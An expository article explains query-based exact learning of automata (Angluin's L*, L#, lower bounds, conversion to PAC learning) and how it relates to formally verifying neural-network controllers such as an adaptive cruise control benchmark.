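# Query-based exact learning and the formal verification of learned controllers

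## What is exact learning, and what would it mean to certify a learned controller?

Exact learning is the study of algorithms that completely identify an unknown machine by asking questions about it. Its best-known result is L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* identifies any finite automaton, one of the simplest mathematical models of a machine, and the number of questions it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton and the length of the answers.

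Formal verification starts with a model of a system and a precise statement of what the system must do, and looks for a mathematical proof that the statement holds in every case the model allows. Here, the systems are controllers, the programs that steer cars, robots and industrial processes. Engineers now often obtain a controller by training a neural network, a function whose many numerical parameters are adjusted by an optimisation procedure until its behaviour scores well. Nobody writes down the rules that such a network follows, and a good training score carries no formal guarantee, as Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026). Certifying a learned controller means proving that it does what it must in every case the model allows.

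### Words, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of letters, a word is a finite, possibly empty, sequence of letters, and a language is a set of words. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) accepts or rejects each word. The University of Oxford's lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* define a DFA by an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each pair of state and letter, and a set F of accepting states. The DFA starts in q₀, reads the word letter by letter, changes state according to δ, and accepts the word if it ends in a state in F. Its language is the set of words it accepts.

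For a small example, suppose a sensor in a car reports at regular intervals whether the vehicle ahead is far (f) or near (n), and the automaton should accept exactly those records in which n never occurs twice in a row. Three states are enough:

- State 0 is the initial state, and the automaton returns to it whenever it reads f after an isolated n. Reading f in state 0 changes nothing; reading n leads to state 1.
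- State 1 means that the last letter was n. Reading f leads back to 0, and reading n leads to state 2.
- State 2 is a trap, which no letter leaves.

States 0 and 1 are accepting. The word fnfn takes the automaton through 0, 1, 0, 1, so the automaton accepts it. The word fnnf takes it through 0, 1, 2, 2, so the automaton rejects that word. The automaton stores only its current state, not the record's length or the number of n's. No finite automaton accepts exactly the words with as many f's as n's, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit while the number of states stays fixed. The languages that finite automata accept are called the regular languages.

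A controller is a reactive system, which keeps responding to its surroundings for as long as it runs, so it has to do more than accept or reject. The usual model for such systems is the Mealy machine. The Indian Institute of Science's lecture slides *model learning* describe a Mealy machine as having the states and transitions of an automaton, but with an output function λ in place of accepting states. λ gives one output letter for each pair of state and input letter, so an input word yields an output word of the same length. For example, a two-state Mealy machine that remembers only the last sensor letter could answer f with "hold speed", a first n with "coast", and an n directly after another n with "brake". The input fnnf then yields hold speed, coast, brake, hold speed. *Introduction to Active Automata Learning from a Practical Perspective* recommends Mealy machines as particularly suited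 to realistic reactive systems. The theory is easier to state for automata that accept or reject, and most of it carries over to Mealy machines.

### Two kinds of question

In Angluin's setting, a learner knows the alphabet but not the machine, and a teacher answers its questions. The teacher may be a person, a program or a test procedure. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines several kinds of question, two of which matter for automata.

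In a membership query, the learner asks whether the unknown machine accepts a particular word. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, its hypothesis, and asks whether it accepts exactly the same words as the unknown machine. The teacher either answers yes or returns a counterexample, a word that one of the two machines accepts and the other rejects.

If the hidden machine is the three-state automaton above and the learner proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything, the teacher might return nn, or fnnf, or a record a thousand letters long with one double n near its end. Angluin requires a learning method to succeed whichever counterexample the teacher returns. Researchers still use the same game. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) restates it to check learning algorithms' query counts in the proof assistant Agda.

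A method exactly identifies a machine if it always halts with a hypothesis that agrees with the target on every input. Angluin stresses how strict this is, since the learner gets only one final guess and must get it exactly right. Approaching the right answer over time is not enough. Hypotheses that the learner tests in equivalence queries count as queries, not as the final guess.

University of Warsaw lecture notes explain that membership queries alone can never achieve this, because infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of answers. A learner that has asked about all 2,047 words of up to ten letters over {f, n} still cannot tell the three-state automaton from a larger one that agrees with it on those words and accepts everything longer. Equivalence queries alone suffice in principle, since the learner can propose all automata in order of size until the teacher answers yes.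 That would take far too many queries for any automaton of interest, so L* uses membership queries to build each hypothesis before proposing it.

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the main alternative, relaxes exact identification. The learner need only produce, with high probability, a hypothesis that errs on at most a small fraction of inputs drawn from a fixed distribution.

### A controller, its plant and a specification

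Adaptive cruise control is a concrete example of the other half of the subject, verification. A car, called the "ego" car, follows another and holds a set speed unless it has to drop back. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version used as a test problem in a yearly friendly competition between verification tools.

The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed of the two cars. Its one output is an acceleration command, which it renews every 0.1 seconds. The plant is the physical system that the commands act on, here the two cars. Six numbers describe its state: a position, a speed and an acceleration for each car. Differential equations govern how these change. For the ego car's acceleration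 a, the equation is

ȧ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001 v²,

where a_c is the network's command, v the car's speed, and the last term stands for air drag. The car therefore does not obey at once; its acceleration moves towards the command over roughly half a second. The closed loop is controller and plant running together, with the plant's state feeding the network and the network's output driving the plant.

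A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always, eventually or never do. In this case the distance to the lead car must never fall below a safe distance, which depends on the ego car's speed:

D_safe = 10 + 1.4 · v_ego.

The benchmark does not give units for distance and speed, but metres and metres per second fit. At a speed of 30, the safe distance is 52. In the scenario to be checked, both cars drive safely until the lead car suddenly slows, and the rule must hold for the next 5 seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and the ego car between 10 and 11, so the initial gap is between 79 and 100. Their initial speeds also vary slightly. Sasaki and colleagues introduce the task as a check for collisions, but the formula is stricter, since a car that comes within 50 metres at a speed of 30 violates it even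 without a collision. A proof establishes only that the formula holds, so the specification needs to be written as carefully as the proof.

### Open loop and closed loop

Some properties, called open-loop properties, concern only the network. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives their general form: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For the cruise controller, one such property might be that the network commands braking whenever the gap is below the safe distance. Whether this holds does not depend on the car or its equations of motion.

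The safe-distance rule is a closed-loop property because it concerns how the whole system behaves over time. It does not follow from the braking property, since a network can satisfy that property by braking hard only once the gap is already too small. Kresse and colleagues make the same point with a car that approaches an obstacle too fast for any braking to help. The car's current state is still safe, but no available action will keep it safe, and the action that caused the problem may have come many steps earlier. The braking property does not follow from the safe-distance rule either, because an absurd output in some region of the network's input space does no harm if the closed loop never enters that region.

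The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) concentrates on open-loop properties, while the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report deals with closed loops. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest round of VNN-COMP in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a model satisfies a specification. It can return three verdicts. "Proved" means the specification holds for every input or starting state in the stated set. "Refuted" means it does not, and ideally comes with a counterexample, which in verification is an input or run that violates the specification. "Unknown" means the verifier reached neither conclusion, for example because it ran out of time.

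Running the network on many test inputs cannot produce the verdict "proved". Liu and colleagues explain that the input space is effectively infinite, so good results on a large sample do not exclude a failure between the sampled points. The cruise-control problem has such an input space because its starting ranges are intervals of real numbers.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false in the model analysed. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance in its class. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Usage varies a little. Liu and colleagues treat a false alarm (a reported violation that does not exist) as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts it against soundness.

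Verifiers give up completeness mostly for speed. They over-approximate, which means they compute a set that is guaranteed to contain all true behaviours but may also contain some that cannot occur. For example, part of a network might compute x − x for an input x between 0 and 1. The result is always 0. Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity, so it assigns the range [0, 1] to both copies of x and the range [−1, 1] to their difference. If the specification requires an output below 0.5, it holds, but this bound is too loose to prove it, so the verifier has to answer "unknown" or try a more precise method. The same bound is tight enough for a sound proof that the output is below 2.

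The same logic applies to closed loops. Kresse and colleagues call a controller certified safe, up to a given time horizon, if an over-approximation of all the states the loop can visit contains no unsafe state. Such a controller is safe up to that horizon under the modelled dynamics. A controller that fails the test may be unsafe, or the over-approximation may be too coarse. They add that computing the reachable states exactly is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. This means no algorithm can do it in every case, so a verifier for that whole class cannot be both sound and complete.

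The field treats a wrong verdict as much worse than a missing one. Under the scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce the violating input, and the organisers run the network on it. Refuting a closed-loop property takes more work, because an ordinary numerical simulation only approximates the true motion. The team behind CORA, one of the tools in the closed-loop competition, first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, the team analyses that run again with sound methods.

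### Where the two subjects meet

An equivalence query is a verification problem in which the teacher must either prove that the hypothesis and target agree on every word or return a counterexample, which the learner needs to continue. A program can decide this by exploring pairs of states if the target is a known finite automaton. The problem is undecidable for arbitrary programs, and *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) notes that applications to smartcards and to network protocols such as TCP and SSH have therefore only approximated the answer. The teacher is not allowed to answer "unknown", so one that cannot decide must either keep searching or answer yes without proof and lose the guarantee of exact identification.

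Verification needs a model, and learning can supply one. A system that nobody can inspect, or whose code no tool can analyse, may still answer membership queries, and an automaton learned from the answers is small and explicit enough to check. To learn an automaton from a neural controller, one must first divide the range of inputs into finitely many pieces, because the controller reads real numbers and an automaton reads letters from a finite alphabet. The sensor in the example above made such a division when it reported only "far" and "near". Kresse and colleagues choose controllers for which this division is exact, meaning that the state space falls into finitely many cells and the controller takes one fixed action in each.

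One route to a certificate is therefore to learn a finite model of the controller and verify the model. How much this establishes about the network depends on how closely the model matches it. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks on the recorded actions of a hand-designed expert, including its additions of numbers with at most three digits. They then extracted finite-state controllers from the trained networks and proved that these controllers carry out the expert's procedure on inputs of any length. The corresponding proof for the networks themselves needs further assumptions, which they could support only by experiment. Their learner worked from recorded traces and made no queries, so the exactness came from the later proof.

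Another route is to verify the network itself. Its weights completely describe what it computes, so nothing has to be learned. A verifier can check open-loop properties by bounding the network's outputs, and closed-loop properties by combining those bounds with the equations of the plant. This takes a lot of computation, and the bounds that keep the computation manageable are loose.

A third option is to bound the failure rate by sampling instead of proving something about every case. This requires only the ability to run the system and see whether it fails, without access to the weights or a set of equations. Suppose the cruise controller keeps its distance in ten thousand simulated runs from randomly drawn starting states. That is good evidence that violations are rare among starts drawn in the same way, but there could still be a small region of starting states from which the gap closes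 every time.

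## How does the L* algorithm identify an automaton from queries?

L* collects words that lead to different states of the hidden automaton. The learner cannot see the states, so it compares words by appending the same suffixes to them and checking whether the automaton accepts the results. Once every transition appears to lead to a state for which it has a word, the learner proposes a hypothesis. Each counterexample exposes a state it has missed.

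The example throughout is the language of all words over {a, b} in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. It contains bbb, babab and bbbbbbb, but not bb or bbbb. Its smallest DFA has four states, one for each remainder. Reading b moves the automaton to the next state in a cycle, and reading a leaves it in the same state.

### When two words lead to the same state

Suppose the learner is testing whether b and bb lead to the same state. The hidden machine rejects both, which doesn't show whether the states are the same. But if the learner appends another b to each, the machine rejects bb and accepts bbb. A DFA's behaviour on a suffix depends only on the state in which it starts reading the suffix, so b and bb must lead to different states. By contrast, no suffix produces different answers for b and ab.

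The Myhill–Nerode theorem turns this test into an exact criterion. Two words are equivalent if, for every suffix, the language contains both extended words or neither. *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (Fisman, 2018) states the theorem this way: every regular language has finitely many classes of equivalent words, and their number equals the number of states in its smallest DFA. In that DFA, two words lead to the same state exactly when they are equivalent. A larger automaton for the same language may send equivalent words to different states, but no query can detect the difference, so L* always looks for the smallest one.

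Fisman explains the algorithm through an infinite table with a row and a column for every word. An entry is 1 if the language contains the row word followed by the column word, and 0 otherwise. Equivalent words have identical rows, so the example's table has infinitely many rows but only four different ones. Any two different rows differ in at least one column, so a few well-chosen columns can separate all four. L* looks for a finite piece of the table with one row per state and enough columns to tell the rows apart.

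### Access words and test words

In the University of Oxford notes' version, the learner keeps a set Q of access words, which stand for states, and a set T of test words, which are the suffixes it has tried. Both sets initially contain only the empty word ε. Two words are T-equivalent if no test word in T distinguishes them. T-equivalence is provisional because a suffix outside T might still distinguish the words, but once a test word has distinguished two words, they remain distinct.

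The learner needs two properties before it can build a hypothesis:

- Separability: no two access words are T-equivalent. All access words then lead to different states, so there can never be more of them than the target has states.
- Closedness: for every access word q and letter a, some access word is T-equivalent to qa. Every transition then leads to a state for which the learner already has a word.

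Separability holds from the start, and every step preserves it. When Q is not closed, some word qa differs from every access word on at least one test, so qa leads to a new state and the learner adds it to Q. The learner repeats this until Q is closed.

The learner then builds a hypothesis automaton whose states are the access words, with ε as the initial state. From state q, the letter a leads to the access word that is T-equivalent to qa. Such a word exists by closedness and is unique by separability. A state accepts if its access word is in the target language. So far the learner has used only membership queries, about words of the form qt and qat with t in T. It now asks an equivalence query.

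### How a counterexample yields a new state

If the teacher returns a counterexample w = w₁…wₙ, the hypothesis follows a wrong transition somewhere along w. Let qᵢ be the access word of the state that the hypothesis reaches after i letters. To find the wrong transition, the learner can replace the first i letters of w with qᵢ and ask whether the target automaton accepts the resulting word, qᵢwᵢ₊₁…wₙ.

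For i = 0 this word is w itself, so the answer is correct for w. For i = n it is qₙ. The hypothesis accepts w exactly when the target contains qₙ, and the hypothesis is wrong about w, so the answer for qₙ is the opposite. The answer must therefore change somewhere between 0 and n, and binary search finds two neighbouring positions where it does. The learner tests the middle position, keeps the half whose ends have different answers, and repeats. The answer may change several times along w, but the learner only needs to find one change.

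Suppose the answer changes between i − 1 and i. Then qᵢ₋₁wᵢ and qᵢ get different answers when wᵢ₊₁…wₙ is appended, although they represent the same state in the hypothesis. The learner adds qᵢ₋₁wᵢ to the access words and wᵢ₊₁…wₙ to the test words. The new test separates the new access word from qᵢ, and the old tests already separated it from all the others, so Q remains separable and gains one word.

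This method goes back to Rivest and Schapire's *Inference of finite automata using homing sequences* (1993). *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (2014) recounts how they showed that a single suffix of the counterexample is enough to make progress, and that the number of membership queries needed to find it grows only logarithmically with the counterexample's length. A counterexample of a thousand letters requires about ten queries.

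### A complete run

The University of Oxford notes apply the algorithm to the example language. At the start, Q = T = {ε}. The target contains none of ε, a and b, so a and b are T-equivalent to ε and the pair (Q, T) is closed. The learner proposes its first hypothesis, a one-state automaton that accepts nothing, and the teacher returns the counterexample bbb.

The hypothesis stays in state ε for the whole word, so the words to compare are bbb, bb, b and ε. The target contains bbb but not bb, so membership flips between positions 0 and 1. The learner therefore adds b to Q and bb to T.

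Now Q = {ε, b} and T = {ε, bb}. The word bb gives the same answers as ε, because the target contains neither bb nor bbbb, so the pair is closed again. The second hypothesis switches between its two states whenever it reads b. Neither access word is in the target, so this hypothesis also accepts nothing, and the teacher may return bbb again. The learner can use bbb a second time because the first pass extracted only one of the mistakes it reveals.

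This time the hypothesis passes through the states ε, b, ε, b. The words to compare are bbb, b·bb = bbb, ε·b = b, and b. The target contains bbb but not b, so membership changes between positions 1 and 2, and the learner adds bb to Q and b to T.

With Q = {ε, b, bb} and T = {ε, b, bb}, closedness fails for the first time. The word bbb is in the target, and no access word is. The learner adds bbb to Q without needing a counterexample. The sets have developed as follows:

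| Stage | Access words Q | Test words T |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ε | ε |
| After the first counterexample | ε, b | ε, bb |
| After the second counterexample | ε, b, bb | ε, b, bb |
| After closing | ε, b, bb, bbb | ε, b, bb |

The answers for the four access words now form this table, where 1 means that the target contains the row word followed by the column word:

| | ε | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
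| ε | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bbb | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows differ. The word bbbb has the row 0, 0, 0, the same as ε, so the fourth b returns to the initial state. Appending an a to any access word leaves its row unchanged. The third hypothesis therefore has four states, with the state reached by bbb accepting, and the teacher answers yes.

### Why it ends and what it costs

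Let m be the number of states of the smallest DFA for the target. Q starts with one word and gains at least one more after every failed equivalence query, but separability limits it to m words. At most m − 1 equivalence queries can therefore fail, so the learner asks at most m, including the final successful one. Once Q has m words, the hypothesis must be correct, because a counterexample would add another word and exceed the limit. The example needed three equivalence queries instead of four because closing the set added one of the states.

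For the membership queries, the learner needs to know the answer for each access word and each one-letter extension of an access word, combined with each test word. That makes (|Q| + |Q||Σ|)·|T| answers, where |Σ| is the number of letters. A counterexample adds one word to each set and closing adds words only to Q, so T never has more words than Q, and neither has more than m. This gives at most m²(1 + |Σ|) queries. The binary searches add about log₂ n for each counterexample, where n is now the length of the longest one. In total the learner needs no more than about

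m²(1 + |Σ|) + m log₂ n

membership queries. With m = 4, |Σ| = 2 and n = 3 this comes to 48 + 6.3, or about 54. The actual run is cheaper. Its final sets call for 36 answers, and because many combinations spell the same word (b followed by bb is the same as bb followed by b), a learner that remembers earlier answers asks about only 19 different words.

The bound depends on n because the teacher may return counterexamples that are longer than necessary. If the teacher always returns a shortest counterexample, the total is polynomial in the size of the smallest automaton alone.

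In practice, m is the quantity to worry about. Another example in the University of Oxford notes is the linear classifier, which multiplies each input bit by an integer weight, adds the results and a constant, and reports the sign of the sum. An automaton can do the same by reading the bits one at a time and keeping the running sum in its state. For ten bits and weights whose absolute values add up to 20, this takes on the order of 200 states. To check whether k such classifiers all return yes, the automaton has to keep k running sums at once, which takes on the order of 200ᵏ states, or 320 billion for five classifiers. L* remains polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the complexity of what the automaton has to describe.

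### Angluin's original table

Angluin introduced L* in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987). The learner keeps an observation table with row words S and column words E. When it receives a counterexample, it adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S without first checking whether they lead to new states, so several rows can represent the same state. For example, a table in Kyoto University's *Learning with queries* has six row words for an automaton with four states.

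Two row words may have equal rows while their extensions by the same letter have different rows, which leaves the hypothesis without a well-defined transition. The Oxford version avoids this problem. The original algorithm instead requires the table to be consistent as well as closed, meaning that if two row words have equal rows, so do their extensions by each letter. When two extensions differ, the learner adds a column labelled with the letter followed by the label of the column where they differed.

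This works rather well on the example. The first counterexample adds b, bb and bbb to S together. The words ε and bb then have equal rows, but their extensions by b, which are b and bbb, do not, so b becomes a column. After that, ε and b still have equal rows, but their extensions b and bb do not, so bb becomes a column too. All four states are now distinct, and the second equivalence query succeeds. However, each counterexample can add n rows to the table, so the number of membership queries can grow in proportion to n instead of log n.

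Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw give a third variant, which adds all suffixes of the counterexample to the test words. The set of access words is then no longer closed, and closing it adds at least one new state. This variant also needs just two equivalence queries on the example, but long counterexamples again enlarge the table, in this case by adding columns. The best variant depends on how much work each kind of query takes.

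### Why one kind of query is not enough

A learner that can make only membership queries needs at least an upper bound on the number of states, which leaves finitely many possible languages. Angluin showed in 1981 that even with this bound, the learner may need exponentially many queries.

Her argument uses automata over two letters that each accept a single word, a 30-letter password. Each automaton needs only 32 states: one for each correct prefix, including the empty one, and a trap for everything else. In Angluin's 1988 version of the argument, the teacher answers no to every membership query and keeps a list of the passwords that the learner has not yet tried, instead of choosing one in advance. Each query removes at most one password, and every password still on the list fits all the answers so far. The learner cannot be sure until only one is left, which takes at least 2³⁰ − 1 queries,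 more than a billion.

L* learns the same family easily. Its first hypothesis accepts nothing, so the only possible counterexample is the password. By the bound above, about 3,200 membership queries are enough to work out the rest of the automaton.

In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, Angluin (1990) gave a negative answer to the open question of whether equivalence queries alone might suffice. Passwords are not a hard case for equivalence queries, because the learner can propose the automaton that accepts nothing and receive the password as a counterexample. This works because the proposed automaton is the majority vote of the family, meaning that most of the candidates agree with it on any given word. A counterexample to a majority vote always eliminates at least half of the candidates, so a learner that could always propose the majority vote would need only about log₂ N equivalence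 queries for N candidates.

Angluin's proof therefore uses families of languages in which every member has a small automaton but the majority vote does not. She shows that any automaton of moderate size then has an "approximate fingerprint", a short word on which it agrees with only a tiny fraction of the family. When the learner proposes such an automaton, the teacher returns this word as the counterexample, which eliminates only the proposal and that tiny fraction. For any polynomial p, one can choose the family so that each query of size at most p(s), where s measures the size of the target, eliminates less than 1/p(s) of the candidates, so more than half of them remain after p(s)/2 queries. Since this holds for every p, a polynomial number of polynomial-size queries cannot be enough to identify the target.

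The result holds without unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP, but it depends on the learner having to propose automata and on the teacher being free to choose the counterexample. Fisman notes that a polynomial algorithm exists if the teacher always returns the first counterexample in a fixed lexicographic order.

Thorsten Wissmann's *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* uses the same password argument to prove that no polynomial learner exists if the teacher rejects wrong hypotheses without giving counterexamples, even when the learner can ask both membership and equivalence queries. A teacher that can only confirm or reject hypotheses is therefore of little use to L*, even if its answers are always correct.

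### Trees instead of tables

Later algorithms use Angluin's two kinds of query but are designed to ask fewer or shorter ones. With a table, the learner applies every test to every word, even when one test would be enough to identify the word's state. A discrimination tree avoids this by arranging the tests as a sequence of decisions. In the example, the tree could start with the test ε. If the target contains the word, the word leads to state bbb. If not, the learner appends b to the word, and if the answer is yes, the word leads to state bb. If the answer is no, the learner appends bb instead, and the word leads to state b if the answer is yes and to state ε if it is no. The learner now needs one query to place the word bbba, instead of the three it needed with the table.

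TTT, which Malte Isberner, Falk Howar and Bernhard Steffen published in 2014, uses a tree of this kind and also replaces long tests with shorter ones that make the same distinction. Length matters because the learner appends each test word to many other words, and a test word taken from a long counterexample can be almost as long as the counterexample.

L#, which Frits Vaandrager and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores all answers in an observation tree, whose branches spell out the words asked so far, instead of using a fixed set of tests. It relies on a relation called apartness. Two words are apart if the learner has already seen some suffix produce different answers after them. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) gives an example with the language of words that have an even number of a's and an even number of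 b's. The recorded answers include a no for aba and a yes for abba, so the words a and ab are apart, with ba as the witness, even though neither is in the language.

L# keeps a basis of words that are pairwise apart, which play the part of access words. The frontier consists of their one-letter extensions outside the basis. Each frontier word has a list of candidates, the basis words from which it is not yet apart. The learner applies the first of these rules that fits:

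1. If a frontier word has no candidates left, it leads to a new state and joins the basis. This takes no query.
2. If the learner has not yet seen the machine's output for some frontier word, it asks for it.
3. If a frontier word still has two candidates, the learner appends the suffix that separates those two and asks about the result. The answer has to disagree with at least one of them, so at least one drops out.
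4. Otherwise every frontier word has exactly one candidate. This determines all the transitions, and the learner proposes the hypothesis.

It processes counterexamples by binary search, as in L*.

This flexibility helps when the teacher cannot always give a definite answer. Laumen and colleagues extend L# to teachers that may reply "don't care" to a membership query, where the goal is a smallest automaton that accepts everything it must and rejects everything it must. An L*-style learner has few ways to continue when its table has missing entries, whereas a tree lets the learner choose other suffixes. Finding a smallest hypothesis also becomes much harder (the underlying decision problem is NP-hard), so they use a constraint solver. In their experiments, the new algorithm solved almost all of a standard set of benchmarks within 200 seconds each, while an earlier L*-based method could handle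 only about half of the set.

### A machine-checked query bound

A query bound depends on the number of states of a machine that only the teacher has. Researchers have long proved such bounds on paper, where they can skip over this difficulty, but a proof assistant such as Agda checks every inference. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* addresses the difficulty by reasoning about all the machines that fit the answers so far. It assigns a number to the learner's current knowledge and proves that this number rises with every query but always stays below a limit set by the size of any machine that still fits. The learner must therefore finish within the query bound even if the teacher makes up its machine as it goes along, as the password teacher does.

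For L#, the number adds up the basis words shown to be apart, the frontier outputs observed and the candidates eliminated, plus an allowance for processing counterexamples. For a Mealy machine with m states and k input letters, and counterexamples of length at most n, the result is a bound of

(k + 1)·m·(m + 1) + (m + 1)·⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1

queries of both kinds together, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A four-state Mealy machine for the counting example, with k = 2 and n = 3, gives 71. The leading term grows in the same way as in the bound for L*, but here every constant is explicit. The bound is also the same whether the teacher reports all the outputs along a word or only the last.

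The formalisation has more than 8,000 lines of Agda. Wissmann wrote the main specification of L# by hand, and the language model Claude Fable produced many of the detailed proofs about it. Agda checks those proofs just as it checks the handwritten ones, so a reader who trusts Agda needs to examine only the definitions and the theorem statement. Wissmann knows of no earlier machine-checked treatment of active automata learning, and he leaves formalising L* to future work.

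## How does exact learning compare with probably approximately correct learning?

L* needs a teacher that can tell whether a hypothesis is exactly right, and few real teachers can. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, replaces that teacher with random examples. The learner's final hypothesis may then contain mistakes, as long as they are rare.

### The two guarantees

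Suppose a learner is trying to find an unknown language L. In Valiant's setting, some probability distribution D assigns a probability to every word. The learner does not know D, but it can call a sampling oracle, which draws a word from D and reports whether L contains it. The error of a hypothesis H is the probability that a single draw gives a word on which H and L disagree:

error(H) = the sum of D(w) over all words w that belong to exactly one of H and L.

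The learner also receives two small positive numbers, the accuracy parameter ε and the confidence parameter δ. It must always halt, and its final hypothesis must satisfy

Pr[error(H) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, at most one run in a thousand may end with a hypothesis that is wrong on more than 1% of draws. The learner needs ε because some words are too rare to appear in any sample of reasonable size, and it needs δ because even a large sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

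| | Exact identification | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner receives | Answers to queries of its choice | Labelled words drawn from D |
| What someone else must be able to do | Decide whether a hypothesis is exactly right, and find a counterexample if not | Draw words from D and label them correctly |
| Final hypothesis | Agrees with the target on every word | Disagrees only on words with total probability at most ε |
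| Chance of a worse result | None | At most δ |
| Where the result applies | Any use of the machine | Uses in which words arrive as D would supply them |

A PAC learner has to succeed for every target in the class and every distribution D. But Kearns and Valiant point out in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that the same distribution supplies the examples and measures the error. The learner may therefore ignore words it is very unlikely to see, since they contribute almost nothing to the error. For automata there is also no neutral choice of D. There are infinitely many words, so no distribution can give them all the same probability, and somebody has to decide which lengths and patterns count as typical.

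### From equivalence queries to random examples

Angluin showed in 1988 how to turn an exact learner that uses equivalence queries into a PAC learner. She had in mind human experts, who can classify individual cases but can hardly be expected to confirm that a complete description is correct. Random testing may therefore be a practical substitute for equivalence queries.

In place of its i-th equivalence query, the learner draws

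qᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

examples, rounded up, and compares their labels with its hypothesis. If a label disagrees, the learner has a genuine counterexample and continues as if the teacher had supplied it. If all of them agree, it treats the answer as yes and halts.

The converted learner fails only if it halts with a hypothesis whose error is greater than ε. Each draw exposes such a hypothesis with probability greater than ε, so the hypothesis survives qᵢ independent draws with probability at most (1 − ε) to the power qᵢ. Because 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is no more than

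e^(−ε·qᵢ) ≤ e^(−ln(1/δ) − i ln 2) = δ/2ⁱ.

The failure probabilities for the first, second and third queries are therefore at most δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8, and so on, which add up to at most δ however many queries the learner makes. The number of queries is not known in advance, so the term i ln 2 halves the allowed failure probability with each successive query. The learner also has to draw new examples for each query, because its current hypothesis already fits the old counterexamples and may depend on them in other ways.

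| ε | δ | Examples for the first query | Examples for the tenth query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 761 | 1,384 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1,451 | 2,075 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | about 7.6 million | about 13.8 million |

Increasing accuracy takes many more examples than increasing confidence, because the sample grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Making δ a thousand times smaller less than doubles the sample for the first query.

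L* asks at most four equivalence queries to learn the four-state counting automaton from the previous section. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, 3,459 random labelled words can replace all four, and the membership queries stay the same. Anyone who can run the machine can label these words by running it, so, as Fisman notes, applications of L* that replace the equivalence oracle with many membership queries get a PAC guarantee.

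### The password that sampling misses

The reverse conversion, from an efficient PAC learner to an efficient exact learner, is not always possible. Angluin's counterexample is the class of single-password languages from the previous section, with n-bit passwords. Here she allows the learner to propose only languages in this class, so an equivalence query, like a membership query, may rule out only one string, and the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries.

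A PAC learner can manage with

(2/ε)(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

random examples. If one of them is in the language, the learner outputs that string. Otherwise, it outputs any string that has not appeared in the sample. To see why this works, call a string common if its probability is greater than ε/2. The sample misses any particular common string with probability at most δ/2ⁿ, and there are no more than 2ⁿ strings, so with probability at least 1 − δ it contains every common string. If the target string has still not appeared, then neither the target nor the learner's guess is common, and the total error is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. For n = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the learner needs 4,155 examples. The exact learner may need 1,048,575 queries.

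The PAC learner usually succeeds here without finding the string. Suppose the string is a 20-bit password and D is uniform over the 1,048,576 candidates. The hypothesis "reject everything" is outside Angluin's class, but it is a valid automaton. It misclassifies only the password, so its error is slightly below one in a million. A PAC learner with ε set to one in a million could output it without drawing any examples.

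This hypothesis is also the first that L* proposes, and a true equivalence query on it reveals the password immediately. A sampled query with ε = 0.01 draws 761 strings, which include the password with a probability of only about 1 in 1,400. With ε at one in a million, the 7.6 million draws almost certainly include it, but trying every password once would be quicker.

Exact identification seems to take little computation because the teacher does most of it when answering equivalence queries. If the program checks a password, a teacher that can read the password in the code can answer in one step, but one that can only run the program may have to try every password.

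The car sensor from the first section, which reports f for far and n for near, shows how this could matter for safety. Under a uniform distribution over records of length 20, a record of twenty n's is exactly as improbable as the password, but on the road it occurs whenever the car spends twenty readings close behind another vehicle. An automaton that is wrong only about this record would be wrong in every traffic jam, even though it meets the PAC criterion for the uniform distribution with ε at one in a million. Drawing D from recorded traffic would fix this problem, but the guarantee would still allow mistakes in situations that are rare in the recordings, which may well include emergencies.

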